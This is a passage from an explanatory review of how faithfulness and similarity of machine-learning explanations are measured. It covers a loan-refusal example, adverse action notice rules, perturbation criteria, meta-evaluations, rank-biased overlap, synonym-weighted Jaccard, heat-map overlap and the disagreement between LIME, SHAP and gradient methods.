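The distribution ν determines which altered inputs the evaluator runs. The assessment rule ℓ turns the model's response to each altered input into a mark for the explanation. The aggregation rule A combines the marks, usually by averaging them. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses a single altered input and marks the explanation by the fall in the model's score. Infidelity uses many altered inputs, marks the explanation on each by the squared error of its prediction (with a minus sign, so that higher is better), and averages the marks.

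A form this flexible could fit almost anything, so Shanklin and colleagues add restrictions. The evaluator can't use further outputs from the model to select the comparisons, and the marks can depend on the model only through its scores on the original and altered inputs. The rebuilt criterion must also rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. They rebuild eight criteria in this way:

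| What it tests | Criterion | Result that counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Attributions predict the size of each change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Attributions rise and fall with the changes in score |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Deleting the rationale lowers the score |
| Dependence | AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) | The score falls quickly as features go, highest-ranked first |
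| Dependence | PGI (prediction gap on important features) | Disturbing top-ranked features changes the output a lot |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | The rationale alone keeps the score high |
| Retained support | Insertion AUC (area under the curve) | Restoring top-ranked pixels to a blurred image quickly recovers the score |
| Retained support | PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | Disturbing the other features changes little |

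Criteria in the same group can still conflict. Comprehensiveness improves only when the score falls, whereas PGI also improves when it rises. Suppose the loan model also subtracted 5 points for a large deposit. A notice that gave an applicant's large deposit as a reason for refusing her would do well on PGI, because changing the deposit changes the output a lot, but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing it makes refusal more likely.

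### Badly measured or incompletely specified?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts arise because researchers share a concept of faithfulness that is incomplete. Researchers agree that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but this doesn't determine what the explanation claims, and we can't check the accuracy of a claim until we know what it is. Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that all the criteria are meant to measure the same quantity and some do it badly. They also reject the view that researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people have rival concepts of fairness.

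They argue that the criteria are not just bad measurements, because each rebuilt version recovers the original exactly. On this view, the criteria differ in the quantity they define and not in how well they compute it. But they could still be imperfect measures of the same thing, just as two exams can define different totals, each computed without error, and both measure the same ability imperfectly.

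The loan model supports their conclusion better. We know all its outputs, and there is no noise or sampling error, so better measurement could not reconcile the results. Yet H and D still rank first on one criterion and D and Q on the other. Each criterion arguably captures part of a single underlying truth, the list of scores for all 16 combinations of the four features. But the applicant receives only two reasons, and she cannot tell from "delinquency and inquiries" which part of the list they summarise.

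The case against rival concepts of faithfulness is less convincing. Shanklin and colleagues observe that all eight criteria depend on the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Their restrictions exclude any other kind of criterion, so the agreement partly results from the selection. They acknowledge that someone could call an explanation faithful only if it describes the model's internal computation. One network might compute 4HU by multiplying, and another by looking up a stored rule for applicants with both problems. Both would give every applicant the same score, so an explanation would get the same result on these criteria for either network. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability would want an explanation that distinguishes them. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, where it seems right.

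Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) offer similar advice for graph neural networks, which handle data such as molecules. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs*, they give faithfulness criteria adjustable parameters and recommend setting them according to the task. They also question whether faithfulness is always a sensible design goal for such networks. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, conflicting scores alone are not a reason to abandon faithfulness as a goal, but anyone who reports a score has to justify the criterion used.

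### What the rules on loan refusals settle

Adverse action notices are a good test case for this because they have legal rules and stated purposes. Shanklin and colleagues examine Nair and colleagues' method, which picks reasons by Shapley value, groups related features into factors, and uses an approved reference applicant as the baseline.

Choosing reasons this way amounts to ranking all notices of a given length by the average Shapley value of the factors they name. Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranking is a variant of faithfulness correlation. The evaluator switches groups of factors to the reference applicant's values, and records how far the score falls and what fraction of the notice's reasons were in the group. The correlation between the two is the notice's score. With m factors, a group of size g gets a weight proportional to

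1 / [C(m, g) × g × (m − g)]

where C(m, g) is the number of groups of that size. For the four factors of the loan model, each single factor and each group of three therefore counts twice as much as each pair. The delinquency-and-inquiries notice wins, with an average Shapley value of 2.75 against 2 for short history and high utilization.

This evaluation depends on the reference applicant. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and is partly meant to show people where they fell short. Both reasons favour a reference applicant who only just qualified. In a similar example from the official interpretation of the rules, the lender compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows this choice, although Nair and colleagues used a more favourable profile in their own illustration, set at the 75th percentile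 of each predictor.

The choice of reference applicant can change which reasons the notice lists. Suppose the reference applicant has high utilization but a long credit history. Her score is still 0, because the interaction requires both problems. Compared with her, our applicant gets 4 for short history, 0 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, whether we use Shapley values or remove features one at a time. The two methods now agree, and the notice lists short history and delinquency, a pair that neither method gave before. Choosing a reference near the passing score therefore narrows the options but still leaves several, since people can barely qualify in many different ways. The official interpretation also gives a second example, which uses the average of all applicants.

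With the original baseline, the rules don't settle how to treat the interaction. Shapley values avoid counting a joint effect twice, but that matters only if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the total. A lender does not have to state shares or explain how a factor counted. One-at-a-time removal better serves the purpose of helping applicants find errors and improve, although it can miss a penalty entirely. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking still has to justify it.

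Even the goal of helping the applicant is ambiguous, because the best notice depends on how many problems she will correct. Correcting short history or high utilization helps most if she corrects only one, but if she will correct both of the reasons she receives, the best notice lists delinquency and either short history or high utilization, for a fall of 7. With the original baseline, neither Shapley values nor one-at-a-time removal produces that notice.

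Congress also required lenders to state their reasons because it expected this to make them less likely to discriminate. That purpose requires the stated reasons to be the real ones, but it doesn't determine how to divide up a joint effect either.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The loan formula gives a sensible answer for every combination of inputs, but a trained model may not. Suppose a lender's data include the number of accounts an applicant has ever opened and the number of payments she has missed. If we set the accounts to 0 and leave the missed payments at 3, no real applicant could match the result. The model will still output a score, but nothing in its training data shows what that score should be. Deleting half the words in a film review also produces a text unlike those a review model was trained on. If the model's confidence then falls, the deleted words may have mattered,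 or the input may have been too unfamiliar.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily someone could exploit this by adding a detector that recognises when a text has words missing, so that the system can respond differently to fragments than to complete texts. On a dataset about the results of clinical trials, the comprehensiveness of *random* explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the system's F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts, stayed at 58.2. LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66, so the measure, which had distinguished LIME from random choice to some extent, now barely did.

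Evaluators can try to make the altered inputs less strange, but there are many ways to do it. Yeh and colleagues note that removing scattered pixels loses very little information because the surrounding pixels remain. They suggest removing whole squares instead. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) replaces outright deletion of words with a softer version that depends on each word's importance.

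A more drastic remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. They compute attributions for every training example, remove the highest-ranked features, and train a new model from scratch on what is left. If the attribution method found the important features, the new model should be much less accurate. The new model has been trained on inputs with missing features, so these inputs are no longer unfamiliar.

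But ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, while a rejected applicant needs an accurate account of the model that scored her. Suppose an applicant's utilization closely tracks how many of her cards are at their limit. If we removed utilization and retrained, the new model could use the card count and lose almost no accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on utilization. ROAR would then make utilization look unimportant. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, and Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that it can score only a method as a whole, not an individual explanation.

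### Testing the criteria

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed methods from psychology, where researchers have to judge a test without direct access to the trait it measures. A valid test must at least be reliable. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and produced heat maps with four explainability methods and an edge detector that ignores the model. They scored the maps with AOPC and a correlation-based criterion, then checked whether each criterion ranked the methods consistently from image to image, whether the methods' scores rose and fell together across images, and whether different criteria agreed about the same maps.

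They found that the criteria could be unreliable for individual heat maps and sensitive to details such as whether removed pixels were replaced with the average colour or a random one. The criteria also didn't seem to measure the same thing. The inconsistency between images is not necessarily a fault, since one method may work better on some images than on others. Disagreement between criteria is also to be expected if they test different claims. The sensitivity to the replacement colour is harder to justify, because nobody looking at a heat map has a particular colour in mind.

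Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested criteria on a logistic regression model, taking each feature's coefficient times its value as the correct explanation. They then shuffled a growing share of these explanations so that they were paired with the wrong inputs. If a criterion works, its scores should get steadily worse as the share grows. A criterion based on removing features in order of importance passed this test, but PGI and a geometric measure of similarity did not.

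On other data, the three criteria gave largely different results about which explanations were most faithful. PGI's results also depended on how many features it disturbed. On a spam-detection dataset, one baseline input produced the highest-scoring explanations when PGI disturbed up to 11 features, a second when it disturbed 12 to 41, and a third when it disturbed more. Barr and colleagues note that there is no theory for choosing this number.

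Another approach is to ask how often a criterion picks the more faithful of two explanations. Chan, Kong and Liang, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), call this diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P(u scores higher than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

The unfaithful explanations were random attributions. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency best combined high diagnosticity with low computation. The criterion that needed the least computation, which checks only whether deleting the top-ranked word flips the prediction, had a diagnosticity below 0.1.

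Beating random numbers is an easy test, and later results were less encouraging. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalised version of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for one of sufficiency. The softer versions reached 0.529 and 0.462. A coin flip would score 0.5 if there were no ties. The criteria compared in the paper still disagreed about which explainability methods were best.

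MetaQuantus, which Anna Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests criteria without assuming that any particular explanation is correct. It checks whether a criterion's scores stay stable under minor noise and change under severe disruption. A criterion could pass both checks and still test a claim the user doesn't care about.

Even a reliable criterion may not give scores that are comparable across tasks. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, a version of SHAP and one-at-a-time removal on 32 datasets, using criteria for faithfulness, stability and complexity. Models that predicted better did not always have better explanations. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features. A lender therefore could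 not safely use a good score on one dataset as the pass mark for another.

### Explanations in words

Random text can't serve as an unfaithful explanation, because it doesn't explain anything. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found a way to produce sensible explanations that are faithful to one language model and unfaithful to another. They edit a model's knowledge in two ways, so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons. For example, if one version identifies Rihanna as a researcher and the other identifies her as a lawyer, both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first version but not for the second. For the first version, a good criterion should score that explanation higher than "She is a lawyer".

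They tested seven criteria on fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning, using two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four criteria alter a model's chain of thought by cutting it short, adding mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots, and check whether the answer changes. Another, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.

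No criterion did significantly better than chance on all the tasks. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, with scores from 0.509 to 0.609, but only five of its eight results were significantly above 0.5. No criterion did significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning. Tests of Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

Some of the worst results are partly an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring. One criterion inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. It scored 0.000 on every task. The criterion only outputs pass or fail, and a tie between the two explanations counts as a failure, so this score doesn't mean that it always favoured the unfaithful one. When Zaman and Srivastava used the change in the model's confidence instead of pass or fail, the score for another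 criterion, which cuts the chain of thought short, rose from 0.030 to 0.752 on fact-checking with Qwen.

The experiment also depends on the edits having worked. If they did, the faithful explanation should usually be less surprising to the edited model than the unfaithful one. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies, perhaps because the edits contradicted widely known facts about capital cities. The highest score in the main results, 0.939 for CC-SHAP on analogies with Gemma, may therefore rest on pairs in which the wrong explanation was labelled as faithful. Even on fact-checking, where the edits were reliable, the criterion that replaces the chain of thought with dots scored 0.824 with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma.

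## How should the similarity of two explanations be measured?

A faithfulness criterion compares an explanation with the model's behaviour. Many evaluations instead compare it with another explanation, so they need a similarity measure, a function that scores how alike two explanations are. Researchers use many such measures, and their results for the two explanations of the rejected loan application range from 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, to −0.78, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings.

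### What the measures are for

The most direct use of a similarity measure is to compare explainability methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 22 of them said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction. They then have to decide whether the methods agree.

Similarity measures can also be used to test stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input barely changes. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, attacked LIME's explanations of text classifiers by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. In one patient's description of symptoms, they changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The model still predicted peptic ulcers, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking.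 An attacker searching for such changes needs to measure how much each one alters the explanation, as does anyone judging how serious they are.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collect formulas for stability. One of them is

max-sensitivity = the largest ℓ(E(x′), E(x)) for any x′ within a distance r of x

E(x) is the explanation of input x, and ℓ is a distance between explanations. The formula doesn't specify ℓ, and researchers have used rank correlations, top-k overlap, cosine and other measures. So the same method could count as stable under one choice of ℓ and unstable under another.

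Evaluators also need a similarity measure to score an explanation against a reference explanation. Any fault in the measure affects the score, even if the reference is perfect.

### From 0.94 to −0.78

For short history, high utilization, delinquency and inquiries, in that order, the Shapley values are (2, 2, 3, 2.5) and one-at-a-time removal gives (4, 4, 3, 2.5). Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores that the two explanations give to feature i. The standard measures are:

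Euclidean distance = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Pearson correlation = the cosine similarity after subtracting each explanation's average from its scores

Spearman correlation = the Pearson correlation of the features' ranks

Kendall correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

top-k overlap = features in both top-k lists / k

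Jaccard index = features in both lists / features in at least one list

| Measure | Result for the loan explanations | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.83 (0 means identical) | The scores themselves |
| Cosine similarity | 0.94 | The proportions between scores |
| Pearson correlation | −0.75 | Which features score above or below average, and by how much |
| Spearman correlation | −0.78 | The ranks of the features |
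| Kendall correlation | −0.6 | The order within each pair of features |
| Top-2 overlap | 0 | Membership of the top two |
| Jaccard index of the top two | 0 | Membership of the top two |

The distance of 2.83 comes entirely from short history and high utilization, since the explanations agree on the other two features.

Cosine similarity is high largely because every score is positive. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so 0.94 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

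The Pearson correlation removes this effect by comparing each score with the average for its own explanation. Short history and high utilization are below average in the Shapley explanation and above average in the other, while delinquency and inquiries are the reverse. No feature is on the same side of the average in both explanations, so the correlation is strongly negative. It equals the faithfulness correlation that Shapley values got when the evaluator removed one feature at a time, because both are the same calculation.

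The Spearman and Kendall correlations use only the order of the scores. Short history and high utilization tie in both explanations, which leaves five pairs to compare. The explanations agree on the order of one pair (delinquency above inquiries) and disagree on the other four, so the Kendall correlation is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6.

All of these numbers are correct. If the lender's notice has room for two reasons, the top-2 overlap matters most, and it shows that the two methods would produce completely different notices. An auditor who only wants to know how many points the delinquency added would get 3 from both methods and could reasonably call them consistent.

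### Measures built from what practitioners notice

Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between explanations. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned the same feature contributing in different directions, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. Sixteen said they check the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score. But 24 said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME's are coefficients and SHAP's are shares of a prediction.

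Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four each give a fraction of the k features with the largest absolute scores. The last two apply to any set of features the user cares about, which here is all four features.

| Measure | What it calculates | Loan result, k = 2 | Loan result, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appear in both lists | 0 | 1 |
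| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same rank | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists with the same rank and sign | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same relative order | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Feature agreement rises to 1 at k = 4 because the model has only four features. Larger models show a similar but less obvious effect. In some of their tests, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in explanations of a model that has seven. Any two sets of five must then share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71.

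Rank agreement has the opposite weakness. If one explanation ranks four features a, b, c, d and another ranks four features e, a, b, c, the shared features are in the same order but none has the same rank in both. The score is 0, the same as for two lists with no features in common.

### Rank-biased overlap

Burger and colleagues needed a measure to guide their attack on LIME, and they set four requirements for it:

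1. Changes near the top of the list should count for more than changes near the bottom.
2. The measure should reflect the features' weights as well as their order.
3. It should handle lists with different features, since an explanation of the altered text can't contain a word that the attacker removed.
4. It should handle lists of different lengths.

Small examples show why the usual measures fail. The Jaccard index treats the lists a, b, c and c, b, a as identical. Kendall and Spearman can tell these apart, but in a list of 26 features they penalise swapping the first two as much as swapping the last two. A distance between scores can be large even when the order hasn't changed, as with weights of 3, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 2. Tracking the centre of mass of the weights can miss a big change. The weights 1, 0, 5, 0, 1 and 1.3, 1.2, 2, 1.2, 1.3 have the same total and centre, although the first explanation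 depends mainly on one feature and the second spreads the weight over all five.

They chose rank-biased overlap, which originated in research on search engines:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × |A_d ∩ B_d| / d

A_d and B_d are the top d features of each list, and the sum runs over every depth d from 1 to the end of the list. At each depth we calculate the share of features the two lists have in common. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights shrink as d increases. A small p concentrates the weight on the first few features.

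For the loan explanations, the overlap is 0 at depths 1 and 2, two-thirds at depth 3 and 1 at depth 4. Even identical lists would score below 1 because the sum stops after four terms. Dividing by the highest possible score corrects for this and gives 0.16 when p is 0.5 and 0.37 when p is 0.9. Burger and colleagues set p according to text length. For film reviews they used 0.75, which gives the top five words about 90% of the weight, and for tweets they used 0.32, which gives the top two about 95%.

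To show the advantage of this measure, they shuffled a list of 50 features 50,000 times and compared each result with the original, concentrating on the top five. The other measures gave a similarity of zero for more than half of the shuffles, while rank-biased overlap gave small but varied scores. The zeros were predictable, because two random sets of five from 50 features have nothing in common 58% of the time. The variety is useful to an attacker, who can tell from a slightly lower score that a change of wording has moved the explanation further from the original. But it doesn't show that rank-biased overlap is better at measuring how similar two explanations are.

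Rank-biased overlap also meets the second requirement only loosely. Its weights depend on p and the rank, not on the importance values in the explanation. An explanation that gives three features 98%, 1% and 1% of the importance would therefore match perfectly with one that gives them 34%, 33% and 33%, if the order is the same.

### Giving credit for synonyms

All the measures so far treat two features as either the same or different, so they work poorly for attacks that replace words with synonyms. If the attacker changes "worried" to "alarmed" and LIME then ranks "alarmed" third, where "worried" was before, the explanation has hardly changed for a reader, but the Jaccard index counts one word lost and another gained.

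Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, proposes giving partial credit. The attack replaces one word at a time, so we know which new word corresponds to which old one. Let M(a) be the word that corresponds to a, or a itself if it hasn't changed, and let Syn be a score from 0 to 1 for how close two words are in meaning. Then

weighted Jaccard = Σ Syn(a, M(a)) / |A ∪ B|

One example is a patient's message that begins "I've been feeling really sick". The attack changes "really" to "real", "sick" to "sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". Four of the seven words in the original explanation (rash, body, feeling and over) remain in the new one, so the ordinary Jaccard index is 4/10, or 0.40. The weighted version is 0.64, which fits an average credit of 0.8 for the three replaced words.

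Burger also suggests a version that counts each replaced pair once in the denominator instead of twice. With the same credits, it would give 6.4/7, or 0.91. The score therefore depends on how the pairs are counted as well as on how close the words are.

Some of the other results for this message are odd. The "Kendall" similarity is 0, because Burger's formula counts the positions where the words differ instead of the pairs of words in reverse order. The four shared words are in nearly the same order, and their standard Kendall correlation would be 0.67. The weighted rank-biased overlap with p at 0.5 is 0.88, although half of the weight is on the top-ranked words, "rash" in one list and "body" in the other. The calculation must have given substantial credit for the similarity of these two words to produce such a high score.

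The weighting greatly affects how vulnerable LIME appears. An attack succeeds if it pushes the similarity below a chosen threshold. On medical symptom descriptions with a threshold of 50%, weighting reduced the success rate from 98% to 8% by the Jaccard index and from 92% to zero by a Spearman-based distance. By rank-biased overlap with p at 0.5, the rate stayed at 24%. Burger concludes that findings of instability based on the first two measures deserve suspicion.

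That seems right about the published attacks, but LIME could still be vulnerable to others. The attacks were designed to lower the unweighted similarity, and replacing a highly ranked word is an easy way to do that. An attacker who knew about the weighting could search for changes that reorder the explanation instead. Burger calculated the weighted scores only after the attacks were complete, because repeating the search would have taken more than a month of computing time.

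The weighting also needs a source of synonym scores. Burger used GloVe, a word embedding, which represents each word as a vector so that words that appear in similar contexts are close together. Switching to another embedding, fastText, hardly changed the results. Switching to WordNet, a thesaurus that either lists two words as synonyms or doesn't, mattered a lot for the Jaccard index. Averaged over the thresholds, attacks on a set of tweets succeeded 54% of the time without weighting, 1% with GloVe and 34% with WordNet. Burger nevertheless says that the choice of source doesn't appear particularly important.

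Embeddings can also make explanations with different meanings appear similar. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors may be close, and an explanation that swapped one for the other would then look almost the same as the original.

### Small shifts in heat maps

Heat maps raise the same problem, but with location instead of meaning. The highlighted regions of two maps are often compared by intersection over union, which is the Jaccard index applied to pixels. Two 10 × 10 pixel squares offset horizontally by five pixels share 50 of the 150 pixels they cover together, so they score 0.33. Two vertical lines, each one pixel wide and directly next to each other, score 0, although few people would notice the difference between the maps.

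Structural similarity was originally a way to measure how much compression or noise had degraded a picture. It compares small windows of the two maps:

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μₐ and μ_b are the average values in the window, σₐ² and σ_b² are the variances, σ_ab is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Unlike intersection over union, structural similarity accounts for local patterns, but it still compares each pixel with the one in the same place.

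Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the usual measures make explanations of images look more fragile than they are. By these measures, random noise can appear to be as strong an attack as one designed to change the explanation. They propose counting a highlighted pixel as a match if it is within w pixels, horizontally and vertically, of a highlighted pixel in the other map. If S and T are the top k pixels of the two maps and N(T) is T together with all the pixels that close to it, one version of their measure is

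tolerant overlap = |S ∩ N(T)| / k

When w is 0, this is the ordinary top-k overlap. For one photograph of a flower, the top 1,000 pixels before and after an attack had an ordinary overlap of 0.14. The score rose to 0.37 with a tolerance of one pixel and to 0.62 with a tolerance of two.

A tolerance raises the score of any pair of maps, including unrelated ones. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Kamath and colleagues report that a one-pixel tolerance raised the average overlap from about 40% to over 90%. They used the top 100 pixels, and with this tolerance each one covers up to nine pixels, including itself. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so the neighbourhoods of 100 well-spaced pixels could cover all of it. Important pixels in a digit tend to be close together, so the real coverage is smaller, but we would need the score for two unrelated maps to know how much of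 the 90% is agreement.

Kamath and colleagues also redesigned an existing attack to target the tolerant measure, which Burger did not do. They expected the attack to become stronger, but it became weaker, even by the tolerant measure. This is some evidence that the tolerance doesn't just hide an easy attack, though they suggest that a fundamentally different kind of attack may be needed.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, show how much can depend on the choice of measure for heat maps. They retrained chest X-ray classifiers with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any individual patient. They then compared the old and new models' explanations when both gave the same diagnosis. They calculated the percentage of pixels whose attributions had different signs, and excluded results above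 15%. For the rest, they calculated the Kendall correlation on pixels with positive attributions. They rejected cosine similarity because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly always at right angles, and distances because they would require normalisation.

Two of the five explainability methods, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, failed the first check because their attributions had different signs on more than 45% of pixels. But the check counts an unimportant pixel in the background as much as one in the lungs. If most pixels have attributions near zero, their signs may be nearly random, and random signs would disagree half the time. Another method, Saliency, passed on every image because it outputs only absolute values and so could not fail. The methods that passed the first check had an average correlation of at most 0.32.

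Manna and Sett conclude that these methods don't seem suitable for models with differential privacy, but they assume that the old and new models reason similarly because both models have the same architecture and gave the same answer. If the retraining changed how the model reaches its diagnoses, a faithful explanation should change too, so low similarity would be correct.

### Explanations in words

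Written explanations are harder to compare because the same reason can have many wordings. The simplest measures count shared words. ROUGE, for example, is a family of measures from research on summaries that count how many words or phrases of a reference text appear in the new text. Consider three sentences that a lender might write:

- You have used most of your available credit.
- Your cards are close to their limits.
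- You have used little of your available credit.

The first two explanations give nearly the same reason, but they share only the word "your", so their Jaccard index is 1/14, or 0.07. The first and third have opposite meanings but share seven of their nine distinct words, so their index is 0.78.

Another approach is to turn each text into a vector with a language model and calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors. This can detect the paraphrase in the second sentence. It may not help much with the third, because texts on the same topic tend to have similar vectors, whether they describe using little credit or most of it.

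Evaluators can also ask a language model to judge whether two explanations give the same reason. They can tell it to ignore style and to treat a reversal as a disagreement, which neither of the other approaches allows. But they also have to define "the same". Zaman and Srivastava's explanations "She is a researcher" and "She is a lawyer" are equivalent as support for the answer that Rihanna isn't a singer, but different as accounts of what the model believed about her. The verdict also depends on which model is the judge and how the instructions are worded, so evaluators should first compare its verdicts with people's on pairs that are worded alike but differ in meaning, and on pairs that are worded differently but mean the same.

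For a loan notice, we could avoid most of these difficulties by extracting the reasons and comparing them as lists of features. This would work less well for a chain of thought, where two texts might mention the same facts but draw different conclusions from them.

### Similarity as people see it

A mathematically sensible measure could still fail to match what people notice. Interviews by Krishna and colleagues suggest that people care more about top features, direction and order than about raw scores. However, what people say they look at may differ from how they react to a pair of explanations.

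In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of bar charts that explained the same prediction about a criminal defendant. Participants said the explanations completely agreed in 4% of responses, mostly agreed in 28%, mostly disagreed in 50% and completely disagreed in 18%. More than three-quarters of the responses were in the two middle categories, so people see agreement as a matter of degree. We can't tell from these totals which of the six measures best predicts the ratings.

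Kamath and colleagues tested their tolerant measure with a survey. Participants saw a picture of a flower and two heat maps, one for the original image and one for an altered version. They said whether the maps seemed related to the image and whether one was different. Kamath and colleagues report that 70% of the results agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with ordinary top-k overlap. But the 70% includes people who found the maps dissimilar but related to the image, as well as people who preferred the map of the altered image. Neither response shows that someone saw the two maps as similar, so the survey is weak evidence for the measure.

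A better test would be to ask people to rate the similarity of many pairs of explanations and then check which measure's scores best match the ratings. Even this would not settle every case, because a developer who wants to know whether a model uses one column of data or another may need a measure that detects differences most people would overlook.

### What to decide before comparing

The similarity of the loan explanations depends heavily on choices that someone has to make before calculating it, such as whether to rescale the scores. The Shapley values add up to 9.5 and the removal scores to 13.5. Converting both to percentages gives them the same total, but it makes the explanations disagree on delinquency (32% and 22%) and inquiries (26% and 19%), the two features on which the original scores matched exactly.

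Another question is how to treat signs. Suppose again that the model subtracts 5 points for a large deposit. One method might give the deposit −5, and another, which reports only absolute values, might give it 5. Feature agreement would count this as a match because it ranks features by absolute score, but a rejected applicant would need the sign to know whether the deposit helped or hurt her application.

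The measured similarity also depends on k. The loan explanations share none of their top two features, two of their top three and all of their top four. A lender with room for only two reasons has a good argument for using k = 2. A researcher comparing methods often has no such limit and could report the overlap at several values of k, along with the overlap expected by chance.

A low similarity score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Burger and colleagues varied only the number of samples LIME draws, using the same texts and model. On average, the resulting explanations were 72% to 84% similar to those from LIME's default setting, depending on the dataset. An equally large difference between LIME's explanations and another method's therefore doesn't show that the two methods work differently.

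Two explanations may also deserve partial credit for citing different features that are nearly interchangeable, such as synonyms or neighbouring pixels. If high utilization closely tracks the number of cards at their limit, one explanation might cite utilization and another the number of cards. An applicant would probably read these as the same reason, but a developer about to delete one of the two columns would not, so the amount of partial credit has to depend on who is using the explanations.

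The choice of how to group the features has the largest effect on this example. Suppose the lender treats short history and high utilization as one factor, as the example of the two arsonists suggested. Removing that factor lowers the score by 4, and its Shapley value is also 4 because it adds 4 points in every order. Both methods also give 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries, so the explanations are now identical and their Spearman correlation rises from −0.78 to 1.

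## What does agreement between explanations show?

Grouping short history with high utilization made the two loan explanations identical, but it didn't show that either was good. People still often treat agreement as a sign of quality. A developer may trust a result more when LIME and SHAP both produce it, and a researcher may defend a new method by showing that its scores correlate with those of an established one.

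Under certain conditions, agreement between explanations is good evidence that they are correct. Suppose a model has seven features, and each of two methods correctly names the most important one 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and each wrong feature is equally likely, the methods will agree on the correct feature in 49% of cases and on a wrong one in 1.5%, so an answer they agree on is correct 97% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, their shared answer is correct only 70% of the time. The calculation also assumes that both methods are designed to identify the same thing.

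### The disagreement problem

The name "disagreement problem" comes from Krishna and colleagues. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. To measure this, they applied six methods to models trained on criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The other four use gradients:

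- The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.
- Gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, and multiplies it by the change in each feature.

For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negative rank correlations for multiple people. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which have 20 features instead of seven. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that region size matters, although the two correlations also come from different pairs of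 methods.

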